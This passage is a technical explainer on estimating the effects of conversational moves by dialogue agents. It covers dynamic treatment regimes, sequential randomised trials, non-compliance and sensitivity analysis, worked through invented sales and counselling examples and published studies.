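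In the example, the best second move is to offer a plan after disclosure (0.8) and to listen otherwise (0.5). Opening with a question is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and opening with advice is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, so the agent should open with the question.

Much of the question's value comes from how the counsellor uses the client's answer. If the counsellor kept listening whatever the client said, opening with the question would succeed 56 percent of the time and opening with advice 53 percent, so the question's advantage would shrink from nine points to three. A study that compared openings but followed a fixed script afterwards could easily miss the question's advantage.

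A more common mistake is to compare openings among clients who gave the same reply. Among those who disclosed the problem, a plan works 80 percent of the time after either opening. Among those who didn't, listening works 50 percent of the time after either. This comparison makes the question appear to have no effect, because the question helps by getting more clients to disclose the problem.

The comparison can even make the question look harmful. Suppose half of clients are talkative. Talkative clients disclose with probability 0.9 after a question and 0.6 after advice, and reserved clients with probability 0.3 and 0, so the averages are still 0.6 and 0.3. Talkative clients then make up 75 percent of those who disclose after a question and all of those who disclose after advice. If talkative clients also tend to do better, advice will look like the better opening among clients who disclosed,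 even though counsellors chose the openings at random.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes how holding an intermediate variable fixed blocks part of the earlier treatment's effect and can also create a spurious association, known as collider bias. Ignoring the reply is also wrong, since that gave the misleading 73 percent for plans. Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, developed their weighted models for cases like this, in which earlier treatment affects a later confounder. Weighting and the g-formula adjust for the reply when estimating the effect of the second move, but let it vary when estimating the effect of the first.

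### What the calculations assume

In *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, Wang and Tom (2025) list four assumptions that connect these calculations to the effects of real decisions. Consistency means that the recorded moves would produce the same outcome if someone chose them deliberately. No interference means that what a counsellor says to one client can't change another client's outcome. This assumption could fail on a helpline where counsellors hold several conversations at once. The other two assumptions are positivity and sequential ignorability.

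Wang and Tom define positivity strictly, requiring that every available treatment have some chance of being given after every possible history. Murphy uses a weaker condition, under which a strategy can be evaluated only if the treatments it would choose are possible in the data. The search for the best strategy then considers only treatments that people sometimes gave after the same history. CHAI similarly restricts its choices to plausible replies.

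Q-learning also requires a good model of the outcome at every turn. Wang and Tom show how this can fail even if the model for the last turn is exactly right. Suppose the log scores disclosure from 0 to 10, and plans become steadily more effective relative to listening as the score rises. The value of the best second move follows the line for listening until plans overtake it, then the steeper line for plans. Because of this bend, a straight-line model of the previous turn can be badly wrong and lead to the wrong opening.

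A neural network can fit the bend, but it needs more data and produces rules that are hard for a clinician to inspect. Advantage learning, or A-learning, models only the difference in expected outcome between one treatment and another. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) compares it with Q-learning and illustrates both on data from a depression study. In the counselling example, the difference between a plan and listening is +0.2 after disclosure and −0.2 otherwise, and the agent needs only these differences to choose its second move. There is no need to model why some clients do well with any counsellor. However, hidden confounding distorts the estimated differences.

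### When counsellors had another reason to offer a plan

Now suppose that a quarter of the clients who don't disclose their problem have already decided to seek help. The counsellor knows which ones from notes on an earlier conversation, but the log doesn't include the notes. A plan works 90 percent of the time for these clients and 10 percent of the time for the others who don't disclose, so the average is still 30 percent. Listening works half the time for both groups.

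Counsellors sensibly offer a plan to half of those who have decided and to a tenth of the others. Among the 400 non-disclosers in the log, those who have decided receive 50 plans, of which 45 succeed, and the others receive 30, of which 3 succeed. The total is still 80 plans, but 48 of them now succeed. In the log, a plan after no disclosure therefore appears to work 60 percent of the time, which is better than the 50 percent for listening.

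Backward induction now yields the rule of asking the question and offering a plan after either reply. The estimated success rate of this rule is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72, but its true rate is 0.60. That is lower than the 0.68 from the correct rule and the 0.664 that the logged counsellors achieved after opening with a question.

Switching to another method wouldn't help. The g-formula and weighting also give 0.72 for this strategy, because neither takes the notes into account.

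As in the sales example, the error also spreads to the earlier turn. The value of reaching a client who hasn't disclosed is overestimated at 0.6 instead of 0.5. A question leads to this state 40 percent of the time, so its estimated value rises by 0.04, from 0.68 to 0.72. Advice leads to it 70 percent of the time, so its estimated value rises by 0.07, from 0.59 to 0.66. The question's estimated advantage therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

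A larger error would reverse the ranking of the two opening moves. If p, the apparent success rate of a plan after no disclosure, is above 0.5, the question's estimated advantage is 0.3 × (0.8 − p). Once p exceeds 0.8, the agent will open with advice because clients who don't disclose their problems appear more likely to succeed. Giving advice and then always offering a plan actually works only 45 percent of the time, less often than any other fixed pair of moves in the example.

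Sequential ignorability is also called "no unmeasured confounders". Murphy suggests that "no unmeasured direct confounders" might be a better name, because a hidden fact is harmless if it influences treatment only through the recorded past. The notes in the example influenced the counsellors directly.

### Why conversations are harder than prescriptions

Ghosh and Chakraborty explain dynamic treatment regimes with a simple trial in which patients start on one of two treatments. Those who respond stay on their treatment, and the others switch to one of two alternatives. This allows only six sequences of treatment, while even a ten-turn conversation with two possible moves per turn would allow 1,024.

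With that many sequences, very few logged conversations match any particular strategy. If sellers chose evenly between two moves at each of ten turns, a fixed sequence would match about one call in 1,024. The telecommunications log of 11,627 sales calls would contain about 11 matching calls, each with a weight of 1,024. One extra sale among them would raise the estimated sales rate by about nine percentage points. Q-learning avoids this by estimating each turn separately and combining the results, but it still needs enough similar conversations at every turn.

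Free text makes it hard to find conversations with the same history. In the counselling example, only four histories are possible before the second move. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* points out that in real dialogues every history may be effectively unique. Positivity could still hold in principle, because a counsellor might have said something else, but the data would contain no second conversation with the same history to compare.

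Wang and Tom note that a model can fill such gaps by extrapolation. A neural network trained on transcripts does this when it gives similar values to conversations with similar wording. The estimate then depends on whether conversations the network treats as similar are also similar in the ways that matter to the client. The network may treat two transcripts that differ only in the word "not" as nearly identical when they call for opposite replies.

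Language models used in medicine face the same shortage of comparable cases. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains a language model to propose treatments by imitating clinicians, and a separate numerical model uses patient outcomes to guide the choice among them. The two are separate partly because training the language model directly on outcomes can give highly variable estimates where its choices seldom overlap with the clinicians'. CHAI has a similar division between proposing and choosing.

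#### Summaries

Analysts can make histories comparable by summarising them, for example by recording only whether the client disclosed a problem. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* proposes estimating a message's effect within groups of conversations that share a feature, such as a low, medium or high level of civility. Coarser groups give analysts more conversations to compare, but those conversations differ more from one another, so it is harder to defend the assumption that no confounding remains.

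Suppose an analyst summarizes the original counselling log but leaves out the client's reply. After a question, plans then succeed 73 percent of the time and listening 53 percent. This 20-point gap overstates the true difference between always offering a plan and always listening, which is four points. An agent trained on this summary would also offer everyone a plan, and would succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 68, even though no information was missing from the original transcript.

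Including more of the transcript therefore makes ignorability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. The best summary would keep everything that influenced both the speaker's choice and the outcome, and discard the rest.

#### The same words, a different move

The effect of a sentence depends on what came before it, whereas a 50-milligram tablet is much the same treatment for every patient. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* gives the example of a chatbot that tells two people it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a long, respectful exchange but patronising after several dismissive replies.

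If the recorded history includes the earlier replies, an analyst can in principle treat the same message sent after different replies as one message in two situations. Grouping the situations together breaks the consistency assumption, because the message no longer has a single effect within the group. Labels for moves cause a similar problem, since "offer a plan" might cover a list of phone numbers or a careful set of steps that the client helped to write. The log gives the average success of the plans that counsellors wrote, but an agent may write different kinds of plans.

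Conversations also vary in length. Wang and Tom's tutorial assumes that everyone reaches the same decision points and that nobody drops out. On Crisis Text Line, texters often stopped replying, and the counsellor's last message may sometimes have been the reason. An analyst can count leaving as a bad outcome and let the number of turns vary. Discarding unfinished conversations would hide the harm done by any move that drives people away.

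### Applications to written exchanges

Researchers have applied these methods to text only a few times, and mostly with artificial data. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024) uses the g-formula to study people who write with a language model. The model suggests text, the person edits it, and the model responds to the edited version. The person's edits are the treatment, and the final text's formality or helpfulness is the outcome.

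Positivity fails for specific edits, such as changing a sentence to "the prince proposed to the princess", which makes no sense in an article about animals. The researchers therefore study changes of style, such as making a passage slightly more formal, because people can apply them to almost any text. They define the incremental stylistic effect as the change in the average outcome per unit of style shift, when the style shifts very slightly at every turn. A neural network finds the common kinds of edit in the log, a second model predicts the outcome from them, and the g-formula averages over the language model's responses.

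Testing the method required knowing what would have happened under different edits, so ChatGPT was used to rewrite texts to have the opposite outcome. The data also contained a planted confounder. In the training data for one task, 80 percent of argumentative articles and 20 percent of creative ones were formal, and in the test data these proportions were reversed. An unadjusted model had a mean squared error of 0.353 on the reversed data. The g-formula reduced it to 0.252 with raw text and 0.219 with the simplified measure of style.

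On the other two datasets, the g-formula barely reduced the error when it used raw text, from 0.351 to 0.346 on general chat and from 0.489 to 0.488 on replies to hate speech. With the simplified measure, the error fell to 0.232 and about 0.272. The correction therefore depended on reducing text to a few dimensions, which fits the argument about positivity.

The experiment doesn't test hidden confounding, because the type of article was recognisable from the text. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon argue that the no-confounding assumption often holds in this setting, since only the language model's responses and the person's earlier edits affect both the next edit and the outcome. This claim seems too strong for human writers. A skilled writer may prefer formal edits and also improve the text in other ways, and an employee may know what a particular client wants. One of their datasets avoids the problem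 only because ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations.

*Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), a second paper by the same researchers, uses backward induction to choose the text itself. Q-learning normally compares all available moves, which is impossible when a move can be any sentence. Their program instead converts a text into a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers step by step to raise the predicted outcome, and converts the result back into words. It starts with the last turn, then uses the improved prediction as the target for the turn before. The paper warns that a model's edits can appear effective only because they coincided with good input from the user.

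One task was to improve messages to medical interns at risk of depression. The interns' questionnaire answers were real, but the messages weren't public, so ChatGPT wrote new ones, about half of them deliberately unhelpful. The program changed "Avoid reaching out for social support" to "Consider reaching out for social support". A classifier labeled 57.3 percent of the best version's rewrites effective, compared with about 23 percent for two existing rewriting methods. This shows that the program can make advice sound helpful, but no intern received the rewritten messages, so their effect on depression is unknown.

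The experiments used only two stages, and the researchers built the training sequences by combining good and bad texts at random. This removed the confounding the method was meant to address. It also meant nobody replied to the first text before the program edited the second. In the counselling example, the open question is valuable because it changes what the client says next, and these experiments contained no such effect for backward induction to detect.

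## Can randomising moves within conversations remove the bias?

The methods for dynamic treatment regimes give the right answers when nothing outside the record influenced both the moves and the outcome. An analyst of old logs has to assume this, but a firm can make it true by running an experiment in which a random number generator chooses the moves.

In the invented sales log, sellers pushed mostly with customers who sounded ready to buy. Suppose the firm now runs a trial in which, each time a seller must push or hold back, a computer picks one with equal probability and shows it on the seller's screen. The computer can't hear the customer, so about half the customers in each group are ready. If the sellers obey, the trial will show the true sales rates of 35 percent for pushing and 45 percent for holding back, as the log did when a language model chose the moves.

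The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of calls needed in each group, or arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sales rates. For a test at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. This gives n = 7.85 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373 calls per arm and 746 in all. The 95 percent confidence interval would extend about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, making it far wider than the interval from a million logged calls, which was centred on the wrong value.

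This trial would not reduce the firm's sales, because choosing moves at random would sell to 40 percent of customers, the same share the sellers achieved by listening. Detecting smaller effects would take far more calls, about 9,700 per arm to distinguish 43 percent from 45 percent.

### Randomise, observe, randomise again

Most conversations contain more than one decision. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, advocates the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which randomises each participant at successive decision points. Her example is a study of alcohol dependence. Patients start with either medication or intensive cognitive behavioural therapy. Over the next two months, clinicians record heavy drinking and classify each patient as a responder or a non-responder. The trial then randomises patients again.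 Non-responders either switch to the other treatment or receive both treatments plus a motivational programme, while responders get telephone monitoring with or without counselling. The outcome is the percentage of days without alcohol over a year.

With two options at the start, two for responders and two for non-responders, the trial contains eight simple strategies. One is to start with medication, add telephone monitoring if the medication works, and switch to therapy if it doesn't. The analyst can compare the strategies by inverse-probability weighting, using probabilities the designers set rather than estimates from a log. Sequential ignorability therefore holds by design, as Ghosh and Chakraborty note, and so does positivity for every option offered.

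Running a separate trial for each decision would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer. The best first treatment depends on what follows it, and a hidden fact can make the best second treatment depend on the first. In Murphy's invented example, half of the patients have highly structured lives and half have chaotic ones, and nobody records which. Among non-responders with structured lives, stepping up treatment gives 30 percent abstinent days and switching gives 20. For those with chaotic lives, the figures are 10 and 15.

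Medication fails for 30 percent of each group, so its non-responders are an even mix, and stepping up works better for them on average (20 percent against 17.5). Therapy fails for only 10 percent of the structured group but 50 percent of the chaotic one, so five in six of its non-responders have chaotic lives, and switching works better on average (15.8 percent against 13.3). A SMART can reveal both results without data on how patients live, because it randomises the second treatment separately after each first treatment. Conversations probably work similarly. Customers who refuse a generous offer are a different group from those who refuse a poor one, so the best next move may differ too.

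### A trial with 61 children

In *Communication Interventions for Minimally Verbal Children With Autism*, Kasari, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) used a SMART to study spoken communication in 61 children aged five to eight who used very few words despite about two years or more of earlier treatment. All the children received play-based therapy that encouraged shared attention and modelled spoken language. The first randomisation determined whether the therapist also used a speech-generating device, such as a tablet that speaks a word when someone touches its symbol.

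After 12 weeks, the researchers compared each child with their starting point on 14 measures of language. Children who had improved by at least a quarter on seven or more measures were early responders and continued as before. Slow responders who already had the device moved from two sessions a week to three. The trial randomised slow responders in the speech-only group again, to either a third weekly session or the device, so it contained three strategies.

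The main outcome was the number of spontaneous communicative utterances in a 20-minute play session led by an adult who didn't know which treatment the child had received. At week 24, children who had started with the device averaged 61.9 and those who had started without it averaged 40.3, a difference of 21.6 (95 percent confidence interval 10.7 to 32.4). Children in the device group spoke over 90 percent of their utterances aloud. Three months after treatment ended, the averages were 52.7 and 45.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

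A separate weighted analysis compared the three strategies. Slow responders in the speech-only group were randomised twice, so they had a one in four chance of receiving their sequence and counted four times. Everyone else counted twice. At week 24, starting with the device and then adding sessions for slow responders gave 58.5 utterances. The two strategies that started with speech alone gave 42.7 and 39.6. The paper's text and table disagree about which of these figures belongs to adding sessions and which to adding the device. Only the lower figure differed from 58.5 by more than chance could easily explain, and the trial didn't show which of the two speech-only starts was better.

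The likely reason is the small number of children. Kasari and colleagues had planned for 97 but found too few who qualified. An estimated 62 percent of the speech-only group responded early, which left about 11 children for the second randomisation, five or six per option. *Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kasari, Shire and colleagues, 2025) later used a two-stage design with 194 children.

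### How many conversations would a longer trial need?

A sales call may contain ten decisions instead of two. Murphy gives a formula for the total number of participants needed to compare two strategies that begin with different moves:

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² · N · σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the strategies' average outcomes and σ² is the variance of the outcome among people following the same strategy. If every turn offers the same number of moves, N is that number multiplied by itself once for each turn. The reason is that only one conversation in N will match a given strategy by chance, and each strategy still needs its 373 matching conversations. For a ten-point difference like the one in the sales example, the totals are approximately:

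| Randomised turns | Two moves per turn | Four moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 746 | 1,490 |
| 2 | 1,490 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 11,900 | 382,000 |
| 10 | 382,000 | 391 million |

Randomising between two moves at each of five turns would take about as many calls as the telecommunications firm's whole log of 11,627. Randomising among four moves at each of ten turns would take far more than the 14.8 million visitors in Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent Javo. Murphy's proposal is for trials that randomise each person two to four times. She recommends a series of small trials that each discard weak options, then a separate trial that compares the finished strategy with current practice. The separate trial matters because the apparent winner's lead over many other strategies is usually partly due to luck.

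#### Averaging over the other turns

A micro-randomised trial avoids most of this growth by estimating only the effect of one move, averaged over whatever else happened. It randomises the same person dozens or hundreds of times. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with simulated clients. After every session, the system assigned one of four review activities with equal probability. The student either received feedback from an AI or didn't, and reflected either on the whole session or on single utterances. The analysis estimates a "causal excursion effect", the effect of changing the treatment at one point while leaving the trial's usual pattern of treatments in place.

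In a sales trial of this kind, the agent could choose at random whether to push or hold back at each of ten turns. If nobody hung up early, 746 calls would provide 373 for each option at every turn, not just the first. The method would suit a dialogue agent, which already makes a decision at every turn and can randomise it without retraining.

The measured effect of a move depends on how the trial randomises the other turns, a problem Murphy points out for SMARTs. In the earlier counselling example, opening with a question beats opening with advice by nine points if the counsellor then makes the best second move. If a trial instead offered clients a plan 80 percent of the time, whatever they had said, the measured advantage would be 12.6 points; at 20 percent, it would be 5.4. Each figure is correct for its own way of choosing the second move, but only the nine-point figure applies to an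 agent that uses the client's reply well. A designer can still recover that figure from the randomised data by backward induction, but this requires modelling each turn.

Micro-randomised trials usually measure an outcome soon after each move, which also reduces the number of participants needed. The counselling question raises the chance that a client discloses the problem from 30 to 60 percent, and 40 conversations per arm would be enough to detect that. Detecting the nine-point difference in final outcomes would take 446 per arm. But a move that improves the early outcome can worsen the final one. A salesperson who gets an immediate "yes" by pushing may also get more cancellations. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops methods for estimating long-term effects from micro-randomised trials, which are needed for a sales agent if the sale comes only at the end.

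Some participants may also go through many more randomisations than others, as happened in the psychotherapy class, where students started sessions when they liked. Talkative customers would similarly contribute more turns to a sales trial, so a simple average over turns would give them more weight than customers who say little.

### Five meanings of "the effect of a conversation"

Randomisation removes confounding only for the thing that the researcher randomises. In *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, the political scientists Fresh and Shin (2026) separate several effects that researchers tend to run together. Five of them matter most for dialogue agents:

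| Effect of | Question for a sales agent | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| An assigned condition | Do customers buy more if the firm assigns them to the "polite" version? | Randomly assigning customers to versions |
| A policy | Do sales rise if the firm deploys agent A instead of agent B? | Randomly assigning customers to agents that stay the same throughout the trial |
| A single message | Should the agent push or hold back now? | Randomising the message at that turn |
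| A feature, such as politeness | Does politeness itself increase sales? | Varying politeness independently of everything else in the message that matters |
| A whole conversation | Would this customer have bought after the conversation another customer had? | No ordinary trial, because the customer helps to produce the conversation |

A condition and a policy are often the same, but a condition can also include an opening message or a different name on the screen. To test a policy, a trial needs an agent that does not learn from earlier customers during the trial, because later customers would otherwise meet a different agent. A SMART identifies the effects of the moves it randomises and of the strategies built from those moves. These strategies are policies in this sense.

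Most experiments with persuasive AI belong in the table's first two rows. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model for two to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies for the entire conversation. This identifies the effect of telling a model to use a strategy, whatever it then wrote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4 to 61.2 percent across five randomly assigned conditions. Picking at random would give 20 percent. The range shows that the system's design matters a great deal, but not which sentences made the difference.

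#### Randomising the next message

To study single messages, Fresh and Shin propose moving the randomisation inside the conversation. When a conversation reaches a turn that the researchers have chosen in advance, the program reads the history H and draws the next message from a set of candidates with known probabilities. Write Q = 1 for the turns at which this happens. The design identifies

E[ Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′) | Q = 1 ],

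the average difference in outcome between messages a and a′ at those turns.

Fresh and Shin relate their design to a SMART, which also randomises after a response. A SMART is usually used to find the best strategy, while their design measures the effect of a particular message. The same data could serve both purposes.

They caution that assuming the recorded history removes all confounding is still a strong assumption. This seems too pessimistic for a program that draws messages at random and logs its whole input. The caution does apply when analysts replace the history with a summary that omits something the program responded to, although weighting by the known probabilities of the messages would correct the bias.

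The result also holds only where Q = 1. A trial that randomises offers of free delivery after customers ask about sizes provides no direct evidence about making the offer at the start of a conversation. Its findings also may not apply after a much ruder opening than the agent used in the trial. Fresh and Shin suggest restricting replies to a fixed list so that similar situations recur more often, but recognise that this may make the conversations less realistic.

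### When speakers ignore the assigned move

So far the sellers have done what the screen tells them. Suppose that they sometimes follow their own judgement instead. When told to push a customer who isn't ready, they hold back half the time, and when told to hold back with a ready customer, they push half the time. Among 1,000 calls, the results would be:

| Way of grouping the calls | Sales rate, push | Sales rate, hold back | Difference |
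|---|---|---|---|
| By the move on the screen | 37.5% | 42.5% | −5 points |
| By the move the seller made | 47.5% | 32.5% | +15 points |

Grouping calls by the move the seller actually made brings the confounding back, because the sellers again chose whom to push. The groups stay randomised if calls are grouped by the assigned move, but this measures the effect of giving the instruction, so the estimate has the right sign but is only half the size of the move's true effect. Detecting an effect this small would also take about 1,500 calls per arm instead of 373.

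The random assignment can still be used to recover the full effect. Sellers pushed in 75 percent of the calls where the on-screen instruction was to push and in 25 percent of the others, a difference of 50 points. Dividing −5 by 0.5 gives −10, the true effect. This calculation treats the assignment as an instrument, a variable that changes the move and affects the outcome only through it. In general, it gives the effect among customers for whom the instruction changed what the seller did. In this example, pushing is equally harmful to everyone, so the effect among those customers is also the overall effect.

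The method fails if the instruction affects sales other than by changing whether the seller pushes. A seller who has to push against their better judgement may sound half-hearted, and the customer may react to that. The method also requires that the instruction never make a seller less likely to push, but resentful sellers might do the opposite of what they are told.

Careful training can reduce the problem. Kasari and colleagues rated a fifth of the therapy sessions and found that therapists carried out about 94 percent of the prescribed procedures. Parents, whom the therapists trained during the second stage, carried out about 67 percent. Both were following a general programme, whereas a seller who receives a new instruction every 30 seconds, sometimes in conflict with what the customer has just said, may well do worse.

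Fresh and Shin raise other difficulties with human speakers. People learn, tire and carry their mood between conversations, so a move assigned with one customer can affect the next. The same words may also mean something different when another person says them.

Compliance is easier to check when the speaker is an AI, but it is still not automatic. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the transcripts of an agent that helped people reflect on their careers with the instructions in its system prompt. A randomised trial across two studies had assigned 222 people to the agent, but 37 never began a conversation. Leaving them out of the trial's main comparison would risk a different bias, since people who drop out early may differ from those who stay.

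### What a crisis line could randomise

Murphy advises designers to limit the options at each decision only for ethical, scientific or practical reasons. On a crisis line, the ethical limits would be severe. If a texter mentions a plan for suicide, the service may require the counsellor to ask about immediate danger. A trial can't randomise when only one move is permitted, so it would provide no evidence about alternatives. An agent bound by the same rule wouldn't need that evidence, but the service wouldn't learn whether the rule was good.

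In other parts of the conversation, several replies may be acceptable. For example, a counsellor may have no good reason to prefer reflecting a texter's feelings back over asking an open question. Randomising between the two wouldn't expose anyone to a reply that a trained counsellor would avoid, but it would override what the counsellor has noticed about this particular texter, which is the hidden information the design has to exclude.

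Counsellors could veto unsafe replies to protect texters without biasing the experiment, provided they did so before the computer chose a reply at random. The counsellor would first mark whether both replies were safe, and the computer would randomise only if they were. The results would apply only to texters for whom both replies were judged safe. If counsellors could see the chosen reply before rejecting it, they would reject one reply more often with some texters than with others. The groups receiving each reply would then differ in ways the log doesn't record.

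Commercial trials also raise questions of consent. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), the AI persuader's instructions allowed it to lie and stated that participants had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and would learn the details afterwards. Ordinary customers have not agreed to anything like that, so a firm should randomise only between moves it would be entitled to make anyway.

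### Politeness comes with other things

Randomly choosing between two messages shows which works better, but not why. A polite message may also be longer, warmer and better informed. Comparing polite with impolite messages gives the effect of politeness if politeness is independent of everything else in the message that affects the outcome, which is unlikely when both come from the same sentence. Fresh and Shin call the resulting error feature bundling bias.

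*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study with this problem, which compared two versions of a chatbot for coaching physical activity. The empathetic version generally wrote longer replies and expressed empathy in every one. Participants rated it as slightly less natural, which the researchers attribute partly to the length. Length could also explain any difference in how much participants exercised.

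Experimenters can separate some features by varying them independently. *Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) analysed an experiment in which 48 people discussed health problems with a chatbot. The chatbot expressed empathy in words, through visual cues, in both ways or in neither. This design separates the effect of the words from that of the visual cues, but the empathetic wording may still differ from the neutral wording in several ways.

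Bundling is a greater problem for theories of persuasion than for a working agent. If the agent only chooses between two fixed messages, its developer needs to know only which one sells more. The reason matters when the agent writes new messages. A developer who credits politeness for sales that were really due to extra product information will train the agent to be polite and uninformative.

### How close have AI experiments come?

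Recent experiments have moved randomisation closer to individual turns. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomised participants daily in a 30-day study, except on the first and last days, which the researchers set aside for evaluation. Each participant received one motivational message a day, chosen or written by one of five systems picked at random that day, some of which used a language model. This is almost randomisation by message, but only the system was randomised, not the wording, and the messages were a day apart.

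In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability*, by contrast, people reported how much they supported a proposition after every message they received, with up to ten messages from each side, so the data show how opinions changed from turn to turn. A language model also scored each message from 0 to 2 on three persuasive features. However, the study did not randomise these features, which depended on how the conversation was going. The persuader had only the conversation and its instructions to work from, so complete records of both could rule out a hidden confounder on its side, but they would not separate the effects of the features from one another.

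*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) intervened on single utterances in recorded conversations where people worked on a task with an AI assistant. The researchers rewrote one thing the person had said, kept the earlier conversation and the state of the task fixed, and replayed both versions to check whether the assistant's next turn contained a particular kind of response. The effects held for four assistant models from three companies. Because a program can answer the same history twice, the researchers could observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a person.

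The replay shows how an assistant reacts to human wording, but a designer of sales or counselling agents needs to know how people react to the agent's wording. None of these experiments randomised an agent's individual replies to live people and then measured the result of the whole conversation. Such a trial is technically simple with an AI speaker, which can generate two acceptable replies, pick one at random, and store both with the probability of each.

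## How much hidden confounding would overturn a learned strategy?

A firm that can't run a trial, or isn't sure one is worthwhile, can still use its old logs to work out how strongly a hidden confounder would have had to influence the speakers to reverse a conclusion drawn from those logs. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes a limit on how much the confounder could change the odds that a speaker makes a given move, then calculates the worst result consistent with both the limit and the logs. The analyst then loosens the limit and repeats the calculation to find the point at which the conclusion no longer holds. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made an early argument of this kind in 1959, in the debate over smoking and lung cancer.

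### Two limits on the odds

The odds of a move are the probability that the speaker makes it divided by the probability that the speaker doesn't. If a seller pushes with probability 0.8, the odds of pushing are 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two conversations with the same recorded history h but different hidden facts, u and u′. It assumes that the odds of a move in one are at most Γ times the odds in the other:

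[ b(a | h, u) / (1 − b(a | h, u)) ] / [ b(a | h, u′) / (1 − b(a | h, u′)) ] ≤ Γ.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares the speaker's odds with the average odds that an analyst can estimate from the log:

1/Λ ≤ [ b(a | h, u) / (1 − b(a | h, u)) ] / [ b(a | h) / (1 − b(a | h)) ] ≤ Λ.

If Γ or Λ is 1, the hidden fact had no influence on the move.

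In the invented sales log, the odds of a push were 4 for customers who were ready to buy and 0.25 for the others, while the average odds were 1. Λ is therefore 4 and Γ is 4/0.25 = 16. With two possible moves, Γ always lies between Λ and Λ². Bruns-Smith (2022) says in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that Γ grows roughly as the square of Λ. A result that holds "up to Γ = 4" may therefore be no more robust than one that holds up to Λ = 2. Some papers use the letter Γ for both quantities, so comparing their figures requires checking the formula first.

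### The worst case for the sales log

Sellers pushed in 500 of the 1,000 logged calls and made 250 sales. To estimate what would happen if an agent pushed everyone, an analyst would ideally weight each pushed call by b(a | h) / b(a | h, u), so that customers whom the sellers were eager to push count for less. The analyst can't see u, but Λ limits the weights. Bruns-Smith shows that each one must lie between

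b(a | h) + (1 − b(a | h))/Λ and b(a | h) + Λ(1 − b(a | h)),

and they must average 1 across the calls that contain the move.

Since sellers pushed half the time, the smallest possible weight is 0.5(1 + 1/Λ) and the largest is 0.5(1 + Λ). The worst case for pushing gives every sale the smallest weight. Half of the pushed calls ended in a sale, so the lowest possible sales rate is

0.5 × 0.5(1 + 1/Λ) = 0.25(1 + 1/Λ).

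The best case for holding back gives every sale the largest weight. Thirty percent of those calls ended in a sale, so the highest possible rate is

0.3 × 0.5(1 + Λ) = 0.15(1 + Λ).

This second formula works for Λ up to 7/3. Beyond that, the calls without a sale would need weights below the minimum to keep the average at 1, and the highest rate becomes 0.65 − 0.35/Λ. The possible sales rates are:

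| Limit on the confounder | Always push | Always hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 (none) | 50% | 30% |
| Λ = 1.25 | 45–55% | 27–34% |
| Λ = 5/3 | 40–60% | 24–40% |
| Λ = 4 (the true value) | 31–69% | 19–56% |
| No limit | 25–75% | 15–65% |

The two ranges meet at Λ = 5/3, where both moves could sell to 40 percent of customers. Pushing is better below that value whatever the hidden fact was, but above it we can't conclude from the log that pushing is better. If a seller starts from even odds of pushing, a factor of 5/3 means pushing some customers 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50, which is a modest shift for someone who can hear the customer's voice.

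At the true value of 4, the ranges include the real sales rates of 35 and 45 percent, but they overlap too much to show that holding back is better. A larger log would not narrow the ranges. Those in the last row hold without any assumption about the sellers. The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990, and Namkoong and colleagues note that they are too wide to establish that one action is better than another.

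At odds of 5/3, the log could look the same even if pushing had no effect. Suppose 400 of 1,000 customers will buy whatever the seller does and 600 never will. Sellers push 250 of the buyers and 250 of the others. The log then contains 500 pushes with 250 sales and 500 other calls with 150 sales, as before. The sellers pushed 250 buyers and did not push the other 150, so their odds of pushing a buyer were 5/3.

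The same construction works for any single choice between two moves with a yes-or-no outcome. The apparent advantage could vanish when Λ reaches the larger of two ratios: the higher success rate in the log divided by the lower one, and the higher failure rate divided by the lower one. For the sales log, these ratios are 0.5/0.3 and 0.7/0.5, so the threshold is again 5/3.

In Petrova and colleagues' charity conversations, the donation rate was 56.0 percent without a guilt appeal and 32.7 percent with one, so the larger ratio is 1.71. Before any adjustment for the text, a confounder that shifted the odds of a guilt appeal by a factor of 1.71 could explain the whole difference. Reluctance to donate may well have raised the odds of a guilt appeal by that much.

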